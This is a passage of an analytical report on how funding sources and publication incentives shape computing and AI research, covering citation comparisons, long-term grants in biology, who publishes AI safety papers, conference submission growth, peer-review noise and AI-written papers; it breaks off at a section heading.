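The median industry-funded paper received about twice as many citations as the median paper with public or nonprofit funding. This does not show that company money improves research, because companies can choose professors who are already well known. Language and vision also account for 58 percent of industry-funded papers, and crowded fields like these produce more citations. Some company papers introduce free tools, such as Meta's PyTorch software for building neural networks, and many people who use the tool cite the paper.

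The correlation between funding type and citations is weak, at 0.133. Funding type therefore accounts for under 2 percent of the variation in citations (the square of the correlation), not the 13.3 percent that Gnewuch and Ruas infer.

One study reported that 12 percent of industry-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number *h* for which *h* of a group's papers from a five-year period have at least *h* citations each.

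Dividing an h-index by the number of papers favours small groups. If a group has 100 papers and an h-index of 10, its ratio is 10 percent. Ten such groups together have 1,000 papers and would need an h-index of 100 to keep that ratio. They would need 100 papers with at least 100 citations each, an average of ten per group, whereas each group alone needed only ten papers with 10 citations each. The ratio therefore usually falls when groups are combined, even though the papers are the same.

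Papers with public or nonprofit funding outnumber industry-funded papers about five to one. With a typical spread of citations, that difference alone would make the industry ratio two to three times higher. The actual ratio is 3.4 times higher, so group size could explain most of the gap. The medians are better evidence because they do not have this problem.

Gnewuch and Ruas also describe industry-funded research as insular. The share of its citations that went to other industry-funded papers was 2 percentage points above the average for the three funding groups. But publicly funded papers and unfunded papers cited their own group at rates even further above average. Researchers tend to cite work close to their own, so a modest preference shared by all three groups is poor evidence that industry-funded research is insular.

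The table probably misclassifies some company research. If Google employees write a paper and acknowledge no funder, the method counts it as unfunded. Professors may also leave out free computing time from companies. The sample excludes NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the researchers could not match it in Scopus.

### Why citing recent work is weak evidence of a short horizon

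Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers cite slightly newer work than other papers. The difference is about seven weeks compared with papers that had public or nonprofit funding, and three and a half months compared with papers that had none. In samples this large, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

Papers with public or nonprofit funding also cite newer work than unfunded papers do. If citing recent work were a sign of short-term thinking, government grants would apparently encourage it too.

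The age of citations also depends on the subject. The Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, appeared in 2017 and quickly changed research on language, so anyone writing about language in 2021 had to cite recent papers. Companies fund a lot of language research, so the choice of subject alone could produce the whole seven-week gap.

Fast growth makes citations newer as well, because most of the papers available to cite are recent. The average existing paper is ten years old in a field whose output grows by 10 percent a year, and four years old in a field that grows by 25 percent. Researchers who chose papers at random would therefore cite newer work in the faster-growing field.

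A paper's references show what it builds on, but they are a poor measure of how long the work took or when its authors expect it to be useful. A team that spent eight years on software that checks other programs for errors would still cite the latest tools, while someone who spent three months adjusting a 1990s algorithm would cite old papers.

Better evidence would show how long companies' agreements with professors last, what happens when the first year goes badly, and how often labs change direction after taking the money. Nobody has yet collected this evidence for a large group of computing labs.

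The effect of a company gift probably depends on what other money a lab has. At the round figures used earlier, a doctoral student costs about $70,000 a year, so a lab that depends on $60,000 gifts cannot safely start one on a five-year problem. But if a government grant already pays the student, the same gift can support a speculative side project that reviewers would have rejected. Company gifts could therefore make research more long-term in well-funded labs and more short-term in labs that depend on the gifts.

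### What longer grants did in biology

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) studied the effect of funding terms by comparing biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit, with similar biologists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research.

HHMI usually appoints a scientist for five years and renews the appointment at least once. It lets scientists change direction, reviews them leniently the first time, and keeps paying for two years if it decides not to renew. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specific project and is hard to renew without results.

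The biologist Mario Capecchi ran into the drawbacks of the NIH approach in 1980, when reviewers advised him to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of his grant on it anyway, and the plan worked within four years. The reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

HHMI selects outstanding scientists, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of its money with their talent. Azoulay and colleagues dealt with this in stages:

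1. They took 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers.
2. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, career age, gender, degree and type of lab.
3. They dropped anyone with no real counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners.
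4. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI scientists. If *p* is the estimated chance of appointment, the weight is proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*), so someone with a 50 percent chance counts nine times as much as someone with a 10 percent chance.
5. They compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment, which removes any lasting difference in talent.

By this estimate, HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers than they otherwise would have, and 97 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also had about a third more flops, meaning papers cited less than any they had published before. More flops would be surprising if HHMI had only picked rising stars, but they are expected if its scientists took more risks. The scientists' topics also changed more after the appointment than those of the comparison group.

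The two groups' output was about the same for three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. An evaluation at the end of a three-year grant would probably have found no benefit.

The method cannot rule out that HHMI's judges were good at spotting people who were about to try something new. HHMI also gave its scientists generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Long appointments, tolerance of failure, freedom to change topic, expert feedback and extra money came together, so the study cannot separate their effects. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for less exceptional scientists, and they do not present the findings as a criticism of NIH.

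Applying the results to computing requires further assumptions. A biologist may need years to breed animals and repeat experiments, while many AI researchers can test an idea in weeks, so computing researchers may need less time on average. But doctorates take about as long in both fields, and some computing problems, such as building a new operating system or proving that a program is secure, take years. HHMI's scientists were also among the few dozen best in their field, unlike most computing professors.

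The study also does not compare companies with governments, because its private funder was a nonprofit. That nonprofit was more patient than the public funder. Azoulay and colleagues cite research finding that corporate laboratories whose heads had more long-term pay produced more heavily cited patents, while short-term incentives made no difference. This suggests that the terms of funding matter more than whether it comes from a company, and that companies can reward patience.

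### Influence on researchers whom companies do not pay

Companies can affect other researchers' choices by publishing work that others follow. Klinger and colleagues found that AI papers with a company author received 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for other papers. Papers with a company author still received about twice as many citations after they adjusted for topic, year and the number of institutions involved.

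About 60 percent of company papers also had a university co-author, so many academics work with companies directly. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) counted 2,528 joint AI preprints in 2021 and 729 by companies alone. But in 2025 joint papers increased by 16 percent, while all AI papers increased by 36 percent and company-only papers grew about as fast as the total. Many papers lacked complete information on their authors' employers, so the totals are rough.

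Company money also influences research through benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare AI systems. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* examined 20 of them, including image recognition and translation. Companies, alone or with universities, had the best system on 26 percent of the tests in 2013 and on 90 percent in 2022. If conference reviewers expect a new method to beat the best result, even professors who have never had a company grant must compete with systems built on company budgets or choose questions where the record does not matter.

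Some of this influence is what good research should have. Academics adopted the Transformer, for example, because it worked. But a high citation count doesn't show whether researchers follow a company because its ideas are better or because it has more computing power or prestige.

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues looked for company influence in what researchers consider worth doing. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), they read the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by the qualities each presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 percent of the papers, the ability to work on new data in 89 percent, efficiency in 84 percent and novelty in 77 percent. Only 15 percent explained how the project met a social need, and two of the 100 mentioned possible harm.

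Over the same decade, the share of these papers with an author or funder from a company nearly doubled to 79 percent. This does not establish that companies introduced the values, because the figures for values combine papers with and without company ties, and academics who review for conferences have their own reasons to like novelty and measurable progress. A later study of abstracts, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), leaves the link between values and funding to future work.

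These values also don't show whether research is short-term, since researchers can pursue performance through a small improvement to last year's system or through ten years of work on a new design. The evidence that few papers considered harm is more informative, but it concerns which questions researchers ask rather than how long they are willing to wait for answers.

Companies have more direct power over their own staff. In 2020 Google objected to a paper on the risks of large language models, and its two leading AI ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs in the dispute that followed (Google maintains that Gebru resigned). Their university co-authors kept their posts, and the paper came out in 2021. Grants give a company less control. For example, the MIT group behind the Brookings article, which warns about industry's dominance, lists Microsoft and IBM among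 its funders.

### Who publishes AI safety research?

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from accidents, misuse and AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It is a useful test of company influence because companies have the best access to these systems but may not want to publicise the systems' faults.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. An AI model sorted the papers into categories. Most comparisons divide each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counts as half an OpenAI paper.

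| Generative AI papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability, whole papers | 795 | 383 |
| All subjects, divided by authorship | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Share on safety and reliability | 12% | 16% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 |

The universities published about twice as many safety papers as the companies, but the companies devoted a larger share of their research to safety. Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the six universities. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each received more citations for their safety papers than any of the universities did.

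The companies concentrated on testing and alignment (training models to behave as intended). The universities did most of the work on bias, such as a model treating job applicants differently by race. Strauss and colleagues, who want companies to open their data to outside researchers, argue that commercial incentives lead companies to neglect harms that appear once people use their products. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects such as medicine, finance and misinformation.

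The figure for universities was only 6 percent, so most of the neglect is common to companies and universities. Companies even published relatively more on factual and coding errors, perhaps because errors put customers off. The counts rely on keywords in titles and abstracts, so they will have missed some papers. Access matters too, because universities mostly cannot see companies' records of how people use their products.

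Company research looks more long-term than critics of company money might expect. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' focus partly to concern about catastrophic risks from future AI, and they would like more attention to present harms. But alignment research also has quick commercial benefits. It makes chatbots follow instructions, and it helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. Because the same research can serve both distant goals and near-term sales, a paper's topic is a poor guide to how far ahead its funder is looking.

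Other counts of who does the work show similar results. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research worldwide, covers far more institutions. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the largest producers but puts Google first for highly cited articles. In *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of co-authorship on 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, universities were at the centre of the network and the leading companies mostly worked among themselves.

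*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the newest count, found 9 safety papers in machine learning for 2019 and 954 for 2026. The share with a link to a specialist safety organisation or funder fell from 5 of the 9 to 150 of the 954, so most of the growth came from researchers outside the organisations that built the field. The count does not separate companies from universities.

### Patient companies and impatient governments

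AT&T, the telephone company that ran Bell Labs, is the classic example of a company willing to fund long-term research. Bell Labs staff invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon published the mathematical theory of information there a year later. Yann LeCun joined in the late 1980s and developed neural networks that could read handwriting. Banks used them to process cheques in the 1990s, but the approach became dominant in computer vision research only after 2012.

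AT&T could afford this because it had a near-monopoly on US telephone service until 1984. Regulators let it recover research costs through phone charges, so its customers paid for the laboratory much as taxpayers pay for NSF. Few companies have such a secure income. Bell Labs is also famous because it succeeded, and its record is no evidence of how many other corporate laboratories gave up early.

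Modern AI companies have also paid for basic research. Google's researchers developed the Transformer as basic research, according to Brookings, and the company put it to use almost immediately. In AI, a new idea can become a product within months, so a company can fund fundamental work without waiting long for a return. This argument is much weaker for subjects with no obvious product, such as the theory of which problems computers cannot solve efficiently.

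Companies can also turn away from long-term research. Google DeepMind began as a research laboratory and now builds Gemini, Google's main AI model. Strauss and colleagues found that it published far less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, which they attribute to that change and to competition. The drop doesn't prove that DeepMind's research became more short-term, because a company can pursue a ten-year project in secret. But academics cannot build on research that stays secret.

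Public funders can be as impatient as companies. DARPA judged university projects every 12 to 18 months in the 2000s, and NSF will tie its X-Labs payments to milestones. Azoulay told MIT News that to branch out, a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished." A three-year government grant that stops at the first disappointment punishes such failure, while a company gift with no deliverables may not, provided the professor does not need another gift next year.

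## Does rewarding the number of papers lower their quality?

Competition to publish first has lowered quality in structural biology, where quality can be measured well. Evidence about rewarding the number of papers is weaker, and researchers dispute the best-known case, an Australian funding formula. In AI, conferences receive more papers than they can review properly. When two committees at a leading conference judged the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The number of accepted papers is therefore a noisy measure of a researcher's work, and researchers can easily raise it by submitting more.

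### How counting papers changes what people write

Hiring committees, promotion panels and grant reviewers rarely have time to read every candidate's work, so many look at how many papers each person has published and where. In computer science, the most prestigious venues are mostly conferences, which review full papers in a single round. The leading AI conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions.

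Counting papers rewards researchers who split their results across several papers. Suppose a complete study has a 40 percent chance of acceptance, and the same results divided into two thinner papers have a 25 percent chance each. The complete study yields 0.4 accepted papers on average, and the split version yields 0.5. The organisers of ICML, one of the largest AI conferences, object to what they call "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many submissions with small variations on one theme. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues write in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that AI tools have made the problem worse.

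Rewarding the number of papers also favours safe topics. A two-year project with a 30 percent chance of producing a paper yields 0.3 papers on average. Eight three-month extensions of existing methods, each with a 25 percent chance of acceptance, yield an average of two. Because authors do not pay for reviews, they can send a rejected paper to the next conference at little cost.

*一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* (侯, 2026), a report for China Science Daily, describes how Chinese undergraduates now plan their degrees around such counts. Computing students who want a place at a leading graduate school commonly join a laboratory in their second year and aim for a paper in their third. One student sent more than 300 emails to possible supervisors in a month, then worked online for six research groups at once. Han Xiaoguang, a professor in Shenzhen, interviewed a student just starting the third year who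 had already submitted a first-author paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading AI conference. A doctoral student had supplied the idea, the work had taken two months, and the undergraduate could not clearly explain what was new about it.

In October 2026 Han and more than 100 colleagues asked professors to stop choosing graduate students by the number of their papers. Many students reacted angrily, partly because some of the signatories had turned them down. Students also have to guess what professors count. Xue Tianfan, another signatory, believed as a student that a top North American university wanted three papers at leading conferences, and learned only later that his supervisor had no such rule. These are a few people's accounts, but they suggest that believing professors require a certain number of papers can be enough to make students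 write more.

### A model in which careless laboratories win

Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* that standards can fall even if nobody cheats. Their computer model treats research methods like inherited traits. In it, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each laboratory has a level of effort from 1 to 100. More effort leads to fewer false positives (results that look real but are not), but also fewer studies.

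Occasionally an old laboratory closes, and a laboratory with a strong publication record founds a new one that inherits its methods with small random changes. In reality, this happens when successful professors train students who later run their own groups, or when other groups copy them.

In the model, the false-positive rate is *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*), where *W* is the chance of detecting an effect that exists and *e* is effort. With *W* at 0.8, the rate is 5 percent at an effort of 75 and 67 percent at an effort of 1. The next table is calculated from the model's equations.

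| Per 100 opportunities to start a study | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies completed | 62.5 | 100 |
| True positive results | 5 | 8 |
| False positive results | 2.8 | 60 |
| Share of positive results that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless laboratory produces almost nine times as many positive results. If laboratories are rewarded only for positive results, more new laboratories inherit its methods, and in the simulations effort fell over time towards the minimum. Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories check each other's findings and penalised those whose results failed to replicate, which slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it.

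The result depends on the assumptions that laboratories succeed only by publishing, that journals print positive results without noticing weak methods, that more careful work always reduces output, and that the proportion of true hypotheses never changes. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) relaxes the last assumption by letting laboratories spend effort on theory to choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. In that model, careful methods can survive even without checks by other laboratories.

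Smaldino and McElreath also looked at real studies in the behavioural sciences and found that the studies' ability to detect effects had not improved in about 60 years, despite repeated warnings. This fits the idea that incentives keep poor methods in use, but the model predicts a decline, not just a lack of improvement.

The model fits some kinds of computing research better than others. A researcher who tries 20 versions of a system and reports the best one, or who tunes the new method carefully but barely tunes the old one, can produce something like a false positive. Mathematical proofs and working programs are easier for others to check.

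### Racing to publish in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive gives each structure objective quality scores, so researchers can measure quality without relying on citations or reviewers' opinions.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) starts from a scientist's choice of when to stop improving a result. Suppose a scientist who is beaten to publication loses half the credit. If a rival has a 2 percent chance of publishing in any given month, waiting a month means an expected loss of 1 percent of the credit, so the scientist should keep working until a month's work improves the paper by less than that. With several rivals and a 10 percent chance, the expected loss is 5 percent, and the scientist should stop much earlier. Hill and Stein predicted that important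 projects would be the most rushed because they attract the most rivals.

The archive's records supported the prediction. Hill and Stein estimated each structure's scientific potential from what was known about the protein beforehand. Structures with more potential attracted more competition, and scientists completed them faster and at lower quality.

Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins have lower-quality structures simply because they are harder to study. They looked at scientists whose jobs put less emphasis on publishing first, mainly members of publicly funded consortia that worked through large numbers of proteins. The link between a structure's potential and its quality was weaker in this group, but it should have been about as strong if difficulty explained everything. They estimated that improving the low-quality structures would have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8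 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

This is strong evidence about rushing, but a scientist can race for one important discovery without caring how many papers they publish. AI researchers probably face both pressures, since conference deadlines are fixed and rivals can post a similar result online within weeks. The same test is hard to repeat in AI, which has no equivalent of the protein archive's scores.

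### The Australian formula

In 1995 Australia began counting publications, regardless of their quality, in the formula that distributed part of its university research money. Each new paper was worth between $761 and $1,061 to a university from 1995 to 2000, according to Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*. Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* reports that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had earned it.

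Australia's share of the papers in a major index of scientific journals rose by 25 percent in a decade. Butler (2003) reported in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* that the country's citation impact fell from sixth place among 11 wealthy countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993. In *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, Butler found that the number of papers grew fastest in journals with less impact.

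The formula cannot easily explain Australia's fall to tenth place, because Australia was already tenth two years before the formula took effect. But Butler found that the gap between Australia and the country in ninth place kept widening afterwards.

van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with more years of data and rejected Butler's main conclusions. They found that Australia's share of papers and the quality of its research both improved after the change. A similar argument followed over Norway, whose formula gave more credit for publications in better outlets. One study concluded that Norway's system had worked better than Australia's, and a reply, *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, argued that the study's own evidence contradicted this.

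Paying for papers probably encouraged Australian researchers to write more, since the reward was direct and universities passed it on. Its effect on quality is uncertain because a country's citation record also depends on its total research budget, which journals the index covers, and how often its scientists work with colleagues abroad.

### More papers in a field, fewer new ideas at the top?

Large numbers of papers could also slow a field by making good new work harder to notice. Chu and Evans (2021) studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects for *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to already famous work, and new papers were less likely to join the most cited. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about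 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published about 100,000.

Chu and Evans suggest that readers faced with too many papers rely on work that is already well known. But fields usually grow as they age, and they acknowledge that their analysis cannot rule out that an older field may have settled on its main ideas for other reasons. The analysis also shows only that the additional papers received less attention, not that they were bad.

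AI partly fits the pattern. The Transformer quickly displaced older methods after 2017, when the NeurIPS conference received about 3,000 submissions, and it remained dominant as submissions grew almost sevenfold by 2025. Readers may have overlooked better designs, or none may have been ready to replace it.

### How fast AI conferences have grown

The figures below come from Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, except for the last two rows, which come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) and ICLR (2026).

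| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 1,678 | 411 | 24.5% |
| NeurIPS 2017 | 3,240 | 691 | 21.3% |
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | 1,899 | 20.1% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 12,345 | 3,218 | 26.1% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |

ICLR's rate includes papers that authors withdrew. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, the conference accepted 39 percent.

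Other conferences have grown just as quickly. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. ICML 2026 received more than 24,000.

Submission numbers for ICLR 2027 passed 60,000 in September, when authors had sent in only abstracts, some of which will not have become full papers. From 2013 to 2026, the conference received 55,972 submissions in total, according to a tally that Hiemstra (2026) shared.

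The growth does not come mainly from a few people submitting very many papers. AAAI's 29,000 papers had 75,000 different authors. If papers averaged five authors, each author appeared on about two. ICLR's organisers report that fewer than 0.2 percent of authors submitted more than 20 papers to the 2026 conference. Many of these authors had acceptance rates well below average, and none had more than 20 papers accepted.

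Many submissions now come from newcomers. ICLR found that about 20 percent of its 2026 papers had no author qualified to review for the conference. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main language processing conferences, received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38 percent of them from authors with no available publication record. Most authors who offered no reviewing help submitted only one paper, according to its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026).

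### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the NeurIPS organisers had two committees independently review 10 percent of submissions, and the committees disagreed on 25.9 percent of those papers. When the experiment was repeated in 2021, the conference received about five times as many submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23 percent of the papers they both reviewed. Beygelzimer, Dauphin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, concluded that rerunning the review would replace about half of the accepted papers, but found no sign that the conference's growth had made decisions more arbitrary.

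If two committees each accept 25 percent of papers and disagree on 23 percent, each rejects nearly half of the papers the other accepts (11.5 out of every 25). Committees choosing by lottery would disagree on only 37.5 percent, because both would reject most papers. Reviewers do much better than a lottery, but a single decision is still weak evidence of a borderline paper's quality.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the original experiment, looked back at the 2014 papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They found where 680 of the rejected papers, about half, had later appeared. Rejected papers with higher review scores went on to receive more citations, but scores did not predict citations among accepted papers. Reviewers were therefore good at spotting weak papers but poor at picking out the best ones. Cortes and Lawrence argue that the field should rely less on papers at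 top conferences when it judges individual researchers.

ICLR seems to have a similar level of noise. *The Review Lottery* (2026) used the conference's public reviews from 2017 to 2025 to simulate pairs of committees. With three reviewers on each committee, the simulation for 2021 matched the 23 percent that NeurIPS measured that year.

### What repeated submission does

Because acceptance decisions are partly random, authors benefit from resubmitting rejected papers. A paper with a 25 percent chance of acceptance each time has a 44 percent chance of being accepted within two tries, 58 percent within three and 68 percent within four (1 − 0.75⁴). The large AI conferences have deadlines at different times of year, so an author can make four attempts in little more than a year.

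Real papers do not all have the same chance of acceptance. Suppose half of them have a 45 percent chance at each submission and the other half have a 5 percent chance, which still averages 25 percent. After four tries, 91 percent of the stronger papers and 19 percent of the weaker ones have been accepted. Resubmission therefore corrects many mistaken rejections of good papers, but it also lets in some weak ones.

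Reviewers bear most of the burden of resubmission. If 100 papers are each submitted up to four times, until accepted, at a 25 percent acceptance rate, conferences receive 273 submissions (100 + 75 + 56 + 42). At ICLR's 2026 average of about five and a half reviews per submission, that is roughly 1,500 reviews for 100 papers. Resubmission also makes submission counts overstate how much new research there is.

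### Papers and reviews written by machines

AI tools let people produce papers easily, even on subjects they do not understand. The chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required authors to write the text largely themselves. They enforced this with Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a paper into passages and estimates whether each contains AI-written text. They rejected 178 of the 969 submissions (18.4 percent) without review and asked for evidence of the authors' own work on another 123.

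NeurIPS reported that an AI-writing detector flagged at least half the text in 28.5 percent of position papers in 2025 and 70.5 percent in 2026. In samples from the conference's track for datasets and evaluations, the share rose from 5.6 to 43.7 percent. The detector flagged no papers at this level from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT came out, which suggests that false alarms are rare. It measures writing style, not the quality of the ideas or experiments.

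TMLR, a machine learning journal, tested authors' understanding more directly. In September 2026 Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, described inviting authors to discuss ten submissions that were heading for rejection. According to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own papers, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract. Because Shah chose papers that already looked suspicious, the test does not show how common the problem is.

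Fabricated citations are easier to prove. ICLR 2026 used software to look for references to publications that do not exist, then had at least three people check each flagged paper. The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed case but did not say how many there were. In total, they rejected 779 papers without review, about 4 percent of submissions, so the share with confirmed fabrications was lower. ICLR (2025) reported during the review that some authors had also submitted slightly reworded versions of the same paper.

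Reviewers use AI too. The organisers of ICML 2026 randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned AI and others to one that allowed limited help. Dudík (2026) found in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions, although reviews under the looser policy were 5.5 to 7 percent longer. But in an anonymous survey of 1,486 reviewers, 22.5 percent of those under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5 percent of those under the looser policy admitted using it in ways the policy forbade. Because many reviewers in both groups used AI, the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the policy than about the effect of AI itself on reviews.

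Authors at ICLR 2027 have complained about their reviews. 机器之心's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026) reports that one author received a review that opened with a chatbot's standard greeting, and another was asked to explain what a standard deviation is. Jiaxin Pei of the University of Texas at Austin made the more serious complaint that AI can list a hundred limitations of any paper, including the best ones ever written, without judging which limitations matter. Such reviews push authors to run extra experiments that do not change the conclusion.

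### What conferences have tried

In 2027, ICLR limited each author to 20 submissions, but authors whose papers included no qualified reviewer could submit only one. The 20-paper limit could do little by itself because it affected fewer than one author in 500. The organisers chose it mainly to stop mass submissions and admitted that 20 papers was far more than one person could reasonably contribute to. The conference still received about three times as many initial submissions as the year before. The organisers planned to reject excess papers at random and to publish data on how the policies worked.

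The limit for newcomers also gives them a reason to add an established researcher who did little work as a co-author. ICLR's organisers acknowledge this and are looking for such cases.

ACL Rolling Review went further in October 2026. Each submission must now name a qualified person who will review other papers, and one person can support at most two submissions. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for any remaining reviewing capacity. An author can be listed on at most 20 submissions per round, and at most five as first author. Because the number of papers reviewed now depends on the number of reviewers, the policy should at least stop the workload from growing faster than the number of reviewers. However, the lottery will also turn away good papers from newcomers with no contacts.

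Google has offered authors automated feedback before they submit. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that 94 percent of participants surveyed after a trial at STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, found it helpful. At ICML, 35 percent of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found serious gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31 percent of those with experimental results ran new experiments. The surveys were voluntary and had no comparison group. The tool may improve papers, but it doesn't give researchers a reason to submit fewer.

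TMLR has introduced yearly quotas for authors and now adds one AI review of each paper's soundness to the usual human reviews. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it for 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility, according to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026).

None of these measures changes what hiring and admissions committees reward. Han's appeal to professors is meant to, but it is voluntary, and he is not confident that it will work.

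### Are scarce grants or company jobs behind the growth?

Low funding rates give professors a reason to publish more papers, but the timing does not support this as the main cause of the growth in AI papers. CISE's funding rate recovered between FY2004 and FY2019, while NeurIPS submissions rose from 822 in 2005 to 6,743 in 2019. The latest surge coincides with the fall in NSF awards, but also with much better AI tools, and many of the authors work outside the United States.

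Comparisons between countries also give little reason to think that more competition for grants improves research. Sandström and Van den Besselaar, in *Making academics compete for funding does not lead to better science*, attribute nearly 70 percent of the differences in countries' highly cited output to how much they spend. They did not test whether competition makes researchers publish more.

Company hiring fits the timing better until 2020, because the share of new AI doctorates going into industry rose along with submissions. After that the share levelled off, while NeurIPS submissions more than doubled in five years. Competition for each job may still have grown. ICLR's organisers believe that tighter academic and company job markets push researchers to publish more, but they have not measured this effect.

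The Chinese students are competing for graduate places, not grants or company jobs. China planned to admit 435,000 undergraduates to computing courses in 2024, over 40,000 more than the year before, which means many more people now want those places. Xue thinks professors and company recruiters have already realised that paper counts no longer identify good candidates. If he is right, the reward students are responding to is disappearing.

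China also provides a rough test of official incentives. The China Computer Federation, whose conference rankings many universities use, lowered the rank of IJCAI, a long-established AI conference. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that Chinese researchers did not submit fewer papers to it in 2026 and still submitted more than researchers from any other country. This suggests that the ranking is not their only reason for submitting. But submissions to AI conferences were rising everywhere, so Chinese researchers might have submitted more papers to IJCAI without the downgrade.

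A better test would compare the number and quality of papers that similar researchers wrote after some of them lost a grant or entered the industry job market. No such study appears to exist for AI.

### More papers can mean more good ones

NeurIPS accepted almost 13 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2014. Even if the average paper is worse, the number of good ones has very probably grown. People who try more things often produce more successes and more failures, as the HHMI biologists did.

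Smaldino and McElreath's model allows for this too. For every 100 opportunities, the careless laboratory finds eight true results and the careful one finds five. But readers must sort through 68 findings to identify the careless laboratory's eight true results, compared with about eight findings to identify the careful one's five. More papers help science only if somebody has the resources to sort through them.

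A steady acceptance rate does not show that quality has stayed the same, because committees can accept about a quarter of whatever they receive. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that decisions would become much more arbitrary if committees accepted a smaller share of papers, but not if they accepted a larger share. That supports accepting more papers, though doing so would not give reviewers more time to read them.

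The trade-off is clearest for newcomers. In 2026, ICLR accepted papers with no author qualified to review at about half the rate of other papers, even among those that went to full review. If these papers made up 15 to 20 percent of those that received a decision, the conference accepted roughly 400 to 600 of them. ICLR's organisers describe many of these papers as excellent, and the one-paper limit for 2027 applies to the newcomers who wrote them.

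## What happens to research when public money is cut suddenly?

The best study of sudden cuts covers US university researchers whose field temporarily lost about half its federal money. They published about 15 percent fewer papers, patented about twice as often and were much less likely to join new technology companies. Private funders replaced part of the lost money. The study has no separate estimate for computing, and the cuts it covers were narrow and short, so it is only a rough guide to the effects of a broad, lasting cut.

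### Why cause is hard to establish

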